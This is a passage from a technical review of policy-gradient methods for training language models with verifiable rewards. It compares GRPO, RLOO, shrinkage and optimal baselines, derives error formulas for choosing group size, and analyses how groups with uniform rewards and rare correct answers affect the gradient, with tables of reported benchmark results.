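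*What Broke & Why* (2026) criticizes GRPO's division by the standard deviation for exaggerating prompts that are "almost decided" at the expense of evenly split ones. In a group of eight with seven successes, the standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so GRPO multiplies the first group's advantages by 3 and the second's by 2. Even so, the evenly split prompt can get the larger update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the size of the gradient for a prompt with success rate $p$, in the large-group limit, as $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO. Both are largest at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.1$, Dr. GRPO's falls from 0.25 to 0.09, while GRPO's falls only from 0.5 to 0.3.

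Two papers defend the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as a step size that adapts to how sharply the objective curves for each prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is the standard transform for giving success rates a constant variance, so noisy prompts no longer dominate. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform to the plain success rate, and compare the dispute to arguing over the best loss function for classification, which varies by task.

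Experiments have found that changing the normalization has small effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%. Two runs without the divisions by standard deviation and length reached 52.9% and 54.4%, an average gain no larger than the spread between runs. Hu and colleagues cite a much larger study, ScaleRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours and found that normalizing over the batch was slightly better than normalizing within each prompt's group.

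### Which GRPO findings apply to RLOO

A finding about Dr. GRPO also applies to RLOO once the learning rate is scaled by $(k-1)/k$, if the clipping, KL penalty and treatment of length are the same. However, papers use the name GRPO inconsistently. The "GRPO-type" estimator in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses the leave-one-out mean without any division, so the paper's main theorems are about RLOO. Venkatraman and colleagues also define their GRPO baseline without the division, which makes it what this report calls Dr. GRPO.

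GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation multiplies all the RLOO advantages in a group by the same positive number, so their signs and ratios stay the same. Findings that depend only on those signs and ratios carry over to RLOO. For example, under either method, a group with equal rewards produces no gradient, every token in a response shares one advantage, and the whole group has to wait for its slowest response.

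Care is needed with findings that depend on the size of the multiplier, such as the best learning rate, how quickly a model improves on its hardest prompts, and how much it helps to filter prompts by difficulty. With 0/1 rewards, the risk is small at $k=4$ and grows with the group size, as the table of weights shows.

GRPO and RLOO differ most when the rewards are scores from a reward model. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. GRPO therefore gives the same advantages for scores of 2.0 and 1.9 as for scores of 5 and −5, whereas RLOO gives advantages of 0.1 and −0.1 for the first pair and 10 and −10 for the second. The paper also studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With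 these rewards, dividing by the standard deviation shifted the probabilities that training settles on by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift varied irregularly with $k$. RLOO's unbiasedness proof does not cover such rewards, so RLOO is not a reliable reference for them either.

*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) compares GRPO and RLOO by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 285 steps and testing it on four benchmarks. The last column gives the noise in the gradient relative to its size, where lower is better.

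| Method | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Relative gradient noise (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.5% | 81.1% | 69.4% | 24.1% | 1.74 |
| ReMax | 45.0% | 82.4% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 1.63 |
| RLOO | 47.5% | 83.9% | 70.6% | 23.8% | 1.67 |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 23.1% | 1.43 |

GRPO beat RLOO on two benchmarks and lost on the other two. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the five-point gap there amounts to two problems. GRPO's lower noise is stronger evidence, because the noise measure does not depend on the scale of the gradient. The accuracies are less informative about the baselines because Huang and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so GRPO's larger advantages produced larger steps at any given learning rate.

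### The argument for a whole-batch baseline

Hu and colleagues object to methods that compare a response only with others for the same prompt, naming both GRPO and RLOO. But much of their argument concerns the standard deviation, which RLOO doesn't use.

Their main theoretical objection to GRPO is that its advantage is biased. They model each reward as the prompt's true mean plus random noise $\epsilon_i$, and call an advantage unbiased if its average, for a given $\epsilon_i$, equals $\epsilon_i$. GRPO's advantage fails this test because the standard deviation in its denominator also depends on $\epsilon_i$. RLOO's passes because it equals $\epsilon_i$ minus the average noise of the other responses to the same prompt, which has an expected value of zero.

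They also warn that GRPO's advantages become very large when the rewards in a group are nearly equal and the standard deviation approaches zero. RLOO's advantages shrink in that case. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO's advantages can't exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight. The warning is more relevant to reward-model scores, where GRPO can turn a negligible difference in scores into a full-sized advantage.

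The remaining objection, which does apply to RLOO, is that a policy that only has to beat its own other responses may overfit to the training prompts instead of becoming good in general. But RLOO's expected gradient is exactly the gradient of the expected reward, and subtracting the batch mean gives the same expected gradient apart from a negligible factor. Training with either baseline therefore optimizes the same objective, but the gradient noise differs.

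Hu and colleagues' most striking evidence for overfitting comes from training on just 30 competition problems from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on these problems and 0% on the AIME 2025 problems, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the AIME 2025 scores were 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because REINFORCE++ also changed the division, and it didn't include RLOO.

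The REINFORCE++ paper compared RLOO with other methods in preference training, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 20,000 prompts. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. REINFORCE++ sampled one response per prompt and RLOO sampled four, so the two methods also differed in how many different prompts each batch contained.

For hard reasoning and tool-use tasks, Hu and colleagues themselves recommend a variant that subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so subtracting the batch mean as well changes nothing. The result is RLOO's advantage multiplied by one number shared across the batch. On mathematics with a Python tool, this variant averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. It also uses a different KL penalty from GRPO, so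 the division may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result supports comparing responses within a prompt, as RLOO does.

### Mixing the prompt's mean with the batch mean

With four responses per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline averages only three rewards, so it is noisy. The batch mean is stable because it averages hundreds of rewards, but it is wrong for any prompt that is easier or harder than average. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It draws on James and Stein's statistical result that pulling the estimates of many means towards a common value can reduce their total error.

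A simple mixture of the group mean and the batch mean would contain the response's own reward and bias the gradient. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave something out at two levels. The first part of the mixture is the ordinary leave-one-out mean, which omits the response itself. The second is the mean reward of all the *other* prompts in the batch, which omits the whole group:

$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j+\lambda\,\bar R_{\text{other prompts}}$$

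The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which gives RLOO, to 1, which ignores the prompt's own rewards. The method estimates $\lambda$ from the other prompts too, so the baseline does not depend on the response it adjusts, and the gradient is unbiased for any $\lambda$.

The best weight balances two errors. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of rewards within a prompt and $s$ the variance of the true success rates between prompts. The sibling mean has an expected squared error of $v=\sigma^2/(k-1)$. With many prompts, the mean of the other prompts has an expected squared error of about $s$. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the mixture's expected squared error is

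$$(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2s$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=v/(v+s)$. With a limited number of prompts, the mean of the other prompts is itself slightly noisy, and Zeng and colleagues obtain

$$\lambda^*=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}$$

If $k=4$, the within-prompt variance is 0.15 and the between-prompt variance is 0.10, then $v=0.15/3=0.05$, and $\lambda^*$ is $0.05/0.15$, or one third, for large $n$. With 64 prompts it is 0.328. If the other prompts have a mean reward of 0.5, a weight of one third changes RLOO's advantages for a group with one correct response from 1 and −0.33 to 0.83 and −0.39. In a group of four correct responses, each gets an advantage of 0.17, whereas RLOO would give each one zero.

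The mixture reduces the expected squared error of the baseline by a third, from 0.05 to 0.033. The noise in the gradient falls much less, because most of it comes from the reward itself. The expected squared advantage falls by about 8%, from $0.15+0.05=0.20$ to $0.15+0.033=0.183$. Like the derivation, this calculation assumes that the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward. The next section covers baselines derived without this assumption.

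The published code gives a smaller weight than the formula. It estimates $s$ from the spread of the observed group means, which includes sampling noise as well as real differences in difficulty, and it divides the within-prompt variance by $k$ instead of $k-1$. In the example, the weight would be about 0.21 instead of 0.33. The baseline's error would still fall by 29%, so little of the benefit is lost.

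### How shrinkage compares with RLOO

Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 64 prompts and four responses to each. Accuracy was 2.3% to 5.5% higher with the shrinkage baseline than with RLOO, in relative terms, so an increase from 50% to 52% would count as 4%.

A smaller experiment is more informative because it compares six baselines with five random seeds each. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K for 500 steps, again with 64 prompts per batch. The average final accuracies were:

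| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 54.7% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 54.8% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean of the other prompts | 54.2% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| GRPO | 53.7% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| RLOO | 54.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Shrinkage | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

Shrinkage came first at every group size, but it beat RLOO by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. With four responses, individual runs ranged from 56.3% to 58.0% for shrinkage and from 55.3% to 56.9% for RLOO. The 0.8-point gap between the GRPO and RLOO averages with two responses also gives a sense of how much chance contributes, because GRPO's advantages are proportional to RLOO's at that group size and the methods should differ at most in step size.

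The gains were much larger on logic puzzles in which the model has to work out who is lying. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 32 prompts and eight responses solved 75.9% of the four-person puzzles with shrinkage and 58.4% with RLOO. On six-person puzzles the scores were 55.3% and 41.3%.

Zeng and colleagues measured the gradient's variance in two ways. During training, it was 11% to 67% lower with shrinkage than with RLOO, depending on the experiment. But the two runs in each pair had different policies after the first update, which may explain part of the difference. The second measurement avoided this problem by using a single fixed model. They sampled 256 responses to each of 128 problems to get a nearly exact gradient, then measured how far estimates from batches of 64 problems were from it. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by 12.5% with two responses per prompt, 8.6% with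 four and 5.7% with eight.

The benefit of shrinkage also depends on how similar the prompts are in content. With four responses per prompt, shrinkage reduced the gradient's variance by 14.7% on one type of puzzle and 11.8% on another, but by only 5.3% on an equal mixture of the two, even though the model succeeded at similar rates on both types.

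## How much noise remains and how many responses to sample

Even with a perfect baseline, RLOO's gradient estimate would be noisy, because each update uses a limited number of prompts and responses. Estimating the baseline from only $k-1$ rewards adds noise. An exact formula separates these two sources, showing how much noise a better baseline could remove and how to divide a fixed number of responses between more prompts and more responses per prompt.

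### An average over pairs of responses

The leave-one-out advantage $R_i-b_i$ is the average of $R_i-R_j$ over the siblings $j$. Substituting this into the estimator gives two terms for each pair of responses, $z_i(R_i-R_j)$ and $z_j(R_j-R_i)$, where $z_i$ is the score function of response $i$. They add up to $(z_i-z_j)(R_i-R_j)$, so

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}(x)=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(z_i-z_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

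Each pair contributes half the product of its score difference and its reward difference. In the one-parameter model of the primes problem, the score functions of a correct and a wrong response always differ by 1, so a mixed pair, with one correct and one wrong response, contributes 0.5 and any other pair contributes 0. If $s$ of the $k$ responses are correct, $s(k-s)$ of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs are mixed, and averaging over all pairs gives the estimate $s(k-s)/(k(k-1))$ used earlier.

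The average of a symmetric function over all pairs of independent samples is a U-statistic, a concept Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. A familiar example is the sample variance, which averages $\tfrac12(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all pairs. Dimitriev and Zhou (2021), in *ARMS*, wrote leave-one-out REINFORCE as a pair average for models with binary variables. In March 2026, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* identified the leave-one-out estimator as a U-statistic and used Hoeffding's theory to work out its noise.

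The six pairs from four responses overlap, so they reduce the noise less than six independent pairs would, but using all of them still helps. Dimitriev and Zhou compared leave-one-out with methods that draw binary samples in negatively correlated pairs. Those methods have less noise with two samples, but leave-one-out overtakes them as $k$ grows because they use only $k/2$ pairs.

### Three sources of error

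Let $V$ be the true expected reward on prompt $x$, $g(x)$ the true gradient for that prompt, and $\epsilon_i=R_i-V$. Since $V$ cancels from $R_i-b_i$, the estimate splits into two sums:

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_i\epsilon_i z_i\;-\;\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\epsilon_j z_i$$

The first sum is the estimate that RLOO would produce with $V$ as the baseline. The second is the effect of the error in the leave-one-out mean. It averages zero because $\epsilon_j$ and $z_i$ come from different responses and each averages zero.

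The two sums are also uncorrelated, because any product of a term from each contains a factor $\epsilon_j$ or $z_i$ from a response that appears nowhere else in the product, and that factor averages zero. Their variances therefore add. The first sum averages $k$ independent terms, so its variance falls as $1/k$. The second averages $k(k-1)$ terms, and each term $\epsilon_j z_i$ is correlated with only one other, $\epsilon_i z_j$, so the sum's variance falls as $1/(k(k-1))$.

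An update averages this estimate over $n$ random prompts, which adds the variation between prompts. The expected squared error of the whole gradient is then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g-\nabla J\|^2=\frac{c_1}{n}+\frac{c_2}{nk}+\frac{c_3}{nk(k-1)}$$

with

$$c_1=\mathbb E\|g(x)-\nabla J\|^2,\qquad c_2=\mathbb E\|(R-V)z-g(x)\|^2,\qquad c_3=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E\|z\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)+\|g(x)\|^2\big]$$

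where the inner expectation and the variance in $c_3$ are taken over responses to one prompt.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $c_1/n$ | how much the true gradient differs between prompts |
| $c_2/(nk)$ | noise from the responses that would remain with $V$ as the baseline |
| $c_3/(nk(k-1))$ | noise from estimating $V$ with $k-1$ rewards |

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* bounds the last term by a quantity proportional to $1/(nk^2)$, and Gong and colleagues derived the exact version in November 2026. The formula covers plain RLOO with fresh responses, without clipping or a KL penalty. It also assumes that prompts can repeat within a batch, but real training runs draw them without repeats, which makes the $c_1$ term slightly smaller.

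### How close RLOO comes to knowing the true value

As $k$ grows, the $c_3$ term vanishes faster than the $c_2$ term, so RLOO's error approaches that of an estimator that uses the exact $V$. This holds whenever rewards are bounded and responses are sampled independently from the current policy.

Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_2$ on five tasks and found values between 0.91 and 1.01. If $c_3=c_2$, the last two terms add up to $c_2/(n(k-1))$, and RLOO with $k$ responses has the same response noise as a baseline equal to the true value would have with $k-1$. The extra noise from estimating the baseline is then 33% with four responses, 14% with eight, 7% with sixteen and under 2% with 64.

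*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* compared the errors directly on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, using three increasingly capable versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Omitting the baseline gave the largest error for every version and group size. Leave-one-out was close to the true value with eight responses and almost indistinguishable from it with 32.

These numbers limit what any better estimate of $V$ can achieve, whether it comes from the shrinkage baseline or from a critic's prediction before the first token. A critic's later predictions, however, can also reduce the noise measured by $c_2$.

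The paper makes two further claims that need stronger assumptions. The first is that the final policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward has the same distribution, in the limit, as if training had used the true value. The proof assumes that the gradient is always large enough, and points accurately enough towards the best policies, that training never gets stuck. This assumption can fail in the one-parameter model, where the gradient $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as $p$ does, even though the policy is then furthest from the best one.

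The other claim is that no baseline that depends only on the prompt has less noise than RLOO when $k$ is large. This requires the squared length of the score function, $\|z\|^2$, to be uncorrelated with the reward. The paper defends this assumption by pointing to the success of PPO and similar methods, which shows that the expected reward is a useful baseline but not that it is the best one.

### When the expected reward is a poor baseline

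The one-parameter model violates this assumption, because its score function ($1-p$ for a correct response, $-p$ for a wrong one) is always longer for the rarer outcome. With four responses, the variance of the gradient estimate is:

| Baseline | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0264 | 0.0156 | 0.0002 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.0176 | 0.0104 | 0.0158 |
| True value, $p$ | 0.0117 | 0 | 0.0144 |
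| $1-p$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $p=0.5$, using the true value as the baseline removes all the noise, because correct and wrong responses both contribute $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, the true gradient. At $p=0.9$, it multiplies the variance by 64 compared with using no baseline. Without a baseline, a correct response contributes 0.1 and a wrong one contributes 0, so most estimates are close to the true gradient of 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct response contributes 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of the rare wrong responses are in the batch.

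A baseline of $1-p$ leaves no noise at any success rate, because it makes both outcomes contribute $p(1-p)$, which is the true gradient. This choice is counterintuitive because the baseline is lowest on the easiest prompts.

A language model has many correct and many wrong responses to most prompts, and the length of a score function depends on the whole response. If that length is unrelated to the reward and $g(x)$ is small compared with the noise, the pattern reverses. The variance is proportional to $p/k$ without a baseline and to $p(1-p)/(k-1)$ with the leave-one-out mean. Leave-one-out therefore reduces the noise when $p$ is above $1/k$. When $p$ is below $1/k$, it increases the noise, by up to a third with four responses.

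The measured ratio $c_3/c_2\approx1$ is what we would expect if length and reward were uncorrelated, but it doesn't rule out a correlation. If correct responses generally had shorter score functions, $c_2$ would be lower on prompts that the policy usually fails and higher on prompts that it usually solves, and these effects could cancel in the average.

### The variance-minimizing baseline

The best baseline for a prompt follows from a short calculation. A baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average gradient, so minimizing the variance is the same as minimizing the expected squared length of the estimate, $\mathbb E[(R-b)^2\|z\|^2]$. Setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

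$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[R\,\|z\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|z\|^2\big]}$$

The baseline $b^*$ is an average reward that gives more weight to responses whose score functions have larger norms. Dayan studied the idea in 1991, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter analysed baselines of this kind in 2004. If the squared norm $\|z\|^2$ and the reward are uncorrelated, $b^*$ equals $V$. Otherwise, using $V$ instead of $b^*$ adds $(V-b^*)^2\,\mathbb E\|z\|^2$ to the variance of each response's contribution.

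Keane and Gao (2022) showed in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better than the value function, as in the one-parameter model. But in most of their reinforcement learning problems, the two reduced variance by similar amounts. They also note that a value function can be used for bootstrapping, which reduces variance further.

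For language models, $\|z\|^2$ is hard to compute for every response because ordinary training software returns only the summed gradient of a batch. OPO, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the response's length in tokens instead. Huang and colleagues weight by the score function itself and include the KL penalty in the reward before averaging. They combine this baseline with a learning rate that rises when the gradient is large relative to its noise. In their tests, each change improved accuracy on its own, and using both improved it most.

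Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give every token position its own baseline. At position $t$, they weight each response's reward by the squared lengths of its token score functions so far, added up from the first token to position $t$. To avoid computing gradients, they replace each squared length with a quantity that needs only the model's output probabilities:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$$

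where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the model has two equally likely options, the chosen token gets a weight of 0.5. If it chooses a token with probability 0.99, the weight is at most 0.0002. A response therefore gains weight mainly at points where the model was uncertain. This quantity is very nearly proportional to the squared gradient of the model's last layer. Extending it to the other layers requires the assumption that gradients pass through them evenly.

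Despite the method's name, Li and colleagues solve a simpler problem at each position, because the exact variance over all token baselines involves products of the score functions of different tokens. Their formula is also slightly biased because it includes the response's own reward and weight. Unlike the bias of the plain group mean, this bias isn't a constant factor, so the learning rate can't absorb it. Leaving the response out of its own weighted average would remove the bias, by the same argument as for RLOO.

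They trained two Qwen models on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt. One answered in text only and the other could run Python. The table gives the best accuracy that each method reached during training:

| Baseline | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2025, Python | AIME 2024, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3% | 31.4% | 18.5% | 27.6% |
| RLOO | 24.4% | 29.0% | 20.1% | 25.0% |
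| OPO, weights from length | 27.3% | 35.3% | 20.8% | 29.9% |
| One weight per response | 30.1% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| Token weights | 30.3% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 41.5% |

The large gains with Python seem to come mostly from keeping training stable. In these experiments, the other methods improved for hundreds of steps, then collapsed as their gradients suddenly grew. SimpleTIR, which prevents collapse by filtering out invalid tool-use attempts, reached 26.7% and 37.9% on the same two tests, so most of the gain over RLOO is possible without token weights. Li and colleagues also found that length is a poor substitute for the squared score function, because its value varied widely among responses of equal length and was sometimes lower for the longer responses in a group.

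With token weights, groups of four responses performed about as well as groups of 32, and training used 66% fewer tokens in text and 68% fewer with Python.

### The best group size for a fixed number of responses

Generating responses is usually the most expensive part of training, so the practical choice is how to divide a fixed $N$. Larger groups improve the baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. Replacing $n$ with $N/k$ in the error formula gives

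$$\frac1N\Big(c_1k+c_2+\frac{c_3}{k-1}\Big)$$

The derivative with respect to $k$ is zero when $c_1=c_3/(k-1)^2$, so the best group size is

$$k^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

The best group size $k^*$ depends on neither $N$ nor $c_2$, so a larger budget should go entirely into more prompts, with $k$ unchanged. Using a group size $k$ other than $k^*$ adds $c_1(k-k^*)^2/(N(k-1))$ to the error. Because of the $k-1$ in the denominator, a group that is too small adds more error than one that is too large by the same number of responses.

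Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio $c_3/c_1$ after 150 training steps, using up to 3,200 prompts with 3,200 responses each. To save computation, they used only the gradients from the last four of the models' 28 layers. The first four rows below are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the last is for one with 7 billion. The last three columns come from applying the error formula to their ratios.

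| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $k$ | Extra error, $k=4$ | Extra error, $k=16$ | Extra error, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 0.3% | 74% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 4% | 16% | 134% |
| Prime factorization | 41 | 7.4 | 7% | 8% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18.1 | 19% | 0.1% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 23.5 | 21% | 0.6% | 4% |

On the two mathematics datasets at the bottom, every group size from 8 to 64 keeps the error within 10% of the minimum. Group size affects the error much more for base conversion, where the true gradient varies more between prompts relative to the noise, so sampling fewer prompts increases the error more.

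### Is the best group size universal?

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls the best group size $k^*$ universal, meaning that for a given model and dataset it doesn't depend on $N$, the number of updates, or the learning-rate schedule. Independence from $N$ follows from the formula. $k^*$ also doesn't depend on training time because the paper defines its constants as the largest values over all possible parameters, which can't change as the policy improves.

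Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, calculate the constants for the current policy instead. They found that the best group size, $k$, differed between datasets and between checkpoints of the same training run. It tended to be larger for the initial policy than later in training, so their method updates $k$ after 25 and 50 steps, then every 50 steps. In both papers, the best $k$ doesn't depend on the budget, but in the later one it changes during training.

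The training results in the earlier paper are weak evidence for a constant $k$. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on GSM8K with $N=1{,}024$ and a method the paper calls GRPO, and repeated each run five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at four of the five checkpoints, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

On the MATH dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per setting, the best group size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 and 128 for a budget of 4,096. The paper suggests that the limited number of training prompts caused this shift. Chance could also explain it, because at the largest budget all six group sizes scored between 76.7% and 77.6%.

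### Choosing the group size during training

Estimating $k^*$ during training is difficult because $c_1$ is small compared with the noise in its estimate. Response noise makes a direct estimate of $c_1$ from a small trial sample too high, so the chosen group is too small. Subtracting the expected noise removes this bias, but the corrected estimate can be zero or negative, in which case the formula gives the largest group allowed.

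Gong and colleagues therefore choose the group size that minimizes the estimated error plus a multiple of its standard error. This penalty discourages large groups when $c_1$ is uncertain. In 27 of the 30 combinations of trial prompts and responses they tested, the rule gave a lower average gradient error than both the uncorrected and corrected estimates.

They then trained models with the RLOO gradient and $N=512$. These are the final accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs:

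| Group size | Equation solving | Base conversion | Decimal arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 68.8% | 48.1% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 70.2% | 50.1% | 79.3% |
| 8 | 54.8% | 68.9% | 50.8% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 51.8% | 67.2% | 50.5% | 79.1% |
| 32 | 49.4% | 62.7% | 48.5% | 79.0% |
| 64 | 44.2% | 61.0% | 47.8% | 78.8% |
| Adaptive | 55.7% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 80.2% |

The formula predicts the best group size well on tasks where the size matters. It gives 3.6 for base conversion and 6.3 for decimal arithmetic, and the best fixed sizes in training were 4 and 8. On GSM8K, all the fixed sizes finished within 0.7 points of each other. Groups of 4 did best there, whereas groups of 32 did best in the earlier paper, which used the same dataset and a model of the same size. With differences this small, neither result justifies preferring one size.

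The adaptive method came first on all four tasks, but it beat the best fixed size by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, which is similar to the spread between runs. Its main practical benefit is avoiding a separate search for a good $k$. The trial samples took 7% to 10% of the training time.

Results on larger mathematics and coding tasks come from single runs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks with adaptive group sizes. With fixed sizes, it averaged 44.2% for 16 responses, 41.4% for 32 and 44.5% for 64. The dip at 32 has no obvious cause, which suggests that chance can move these averages by about three points. On three coding benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model solved an average of 38.1% of problems with adaptive group sizes and at most 37.6% with a fixed size.

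All these experiments sample the same number of responses for every prompt in a batch. Gong and colleagues suggest varying this number by prompt, because extra responses may add little on prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

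## What happens when correct answers are rare

If all $k$ responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every RLOO advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. With 0/1 rewards, this happens when all the responses are correct, with probability $p^k$, or all are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^k$:

$$P(\text{uniform group})=p^k+(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ |
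|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

A policy produces as many uniform groups on a prompt it solves 99% of the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. About half the groups were uniform on mathematics and about 60% on logic puzzles. In a run described in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share of uniform groups peaked at 85%.

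The gradient is exactly zero only if the total rewards in the group are equal. RLOO normally subtracts a KL penalty from each reward, so a group of wrong answers still produces a small update, which only pulls the policy back towards the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect with GRPO. When the training set contained only problems that the model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

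When correct answers are rare, a secondary reward can dominate training. *LightningRL* (2026) describes training a model to answer both correctly and quickly. When every answer in a group was wrong, only speed distinguished their rewards, and the model often learned to answer quickly rather than correctly.

### Noise and missing successes

Rare correct answers cause two problems that are easy to confuse. Gradient estimates become noisy, though a baseline or a larger batch can reduce the noise. The policy may also never produce a correct response, in which case no baseline can help.

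For one prompt with 0/1 rewards, the true gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta p=p\;\mathbb E[z\mid\text{correct}]$$

so it points towards the correct responses. The score function averages zero over all responses, which means that the wrong ones also carry some information about this direction, but very little. With the true success rate as the baseline, correct responses supply a share $1-p$ of the expected gradient and wrong ones supply a share $p$. At $p=0.01$, 99% of the expected gradient comes from the 1% of responses that are correct.

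The mean reward is also a weak baseline when correct answers are rare, because it is close to zero. Subtracting 0.01 only changes the advantages from 1 and 0 to 0.99 and −0.01. Under the previous section's approximation, in which the length of the score function is unrelated to the reward, using the leave-one-out mean with eight responses instead of no baseline raises the gradient's variance by about 13% at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.99$, where uniform groups are just as common, it reduces the variance by a factor of almost 90.

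Suppose a batch contains 500 prompts, each with a 1% success rate and eight responses. About 92% of the groups give no gradient, but the problem is only noise, because the batch still contains around 40 correct responses and a larger batch would contain more. If the success rate were one in a million, a batch of the same size would contain a correct response about once in 250 updates.

Many groups in which every sampled answer is wrong come from problems the model can solve with more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. The model solved 26.5% of them in one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

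### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling, a widely used way to handle uniform groups. The software samples $k$ responses to each prompt in a batch, discards the groups that are all correct or all wrong, and draws new prompts until it has enough mixed groups. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, but dynamic sampling works the same way with leave-one-out advantages.

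The effect on the gradient follows from the fact that uniform groups contribute zero. Let $m=1-p^k-(1-p)^k$ be the probability of a mixed group. RLOO's average over all groups is the true gradient, so

$$\nabla_\theta p=m\,\mathbb E[\hat g\mid\text{mixed}]+(1-m)\times0,\qquad \mathbb E[\hat g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p^k-(1-p)^k}$$

At $p=0.01$ and $k=8$, a kept group therefore has an expected gradient about 13 times the prompt's true gradient. At $p=0.5$ the factor is 1.008. If the software kept drawing new groups for the *same* prompt until one was mixed, training would weight each prompt by this factor, giving extra weight to hard and nearly solved prompts.

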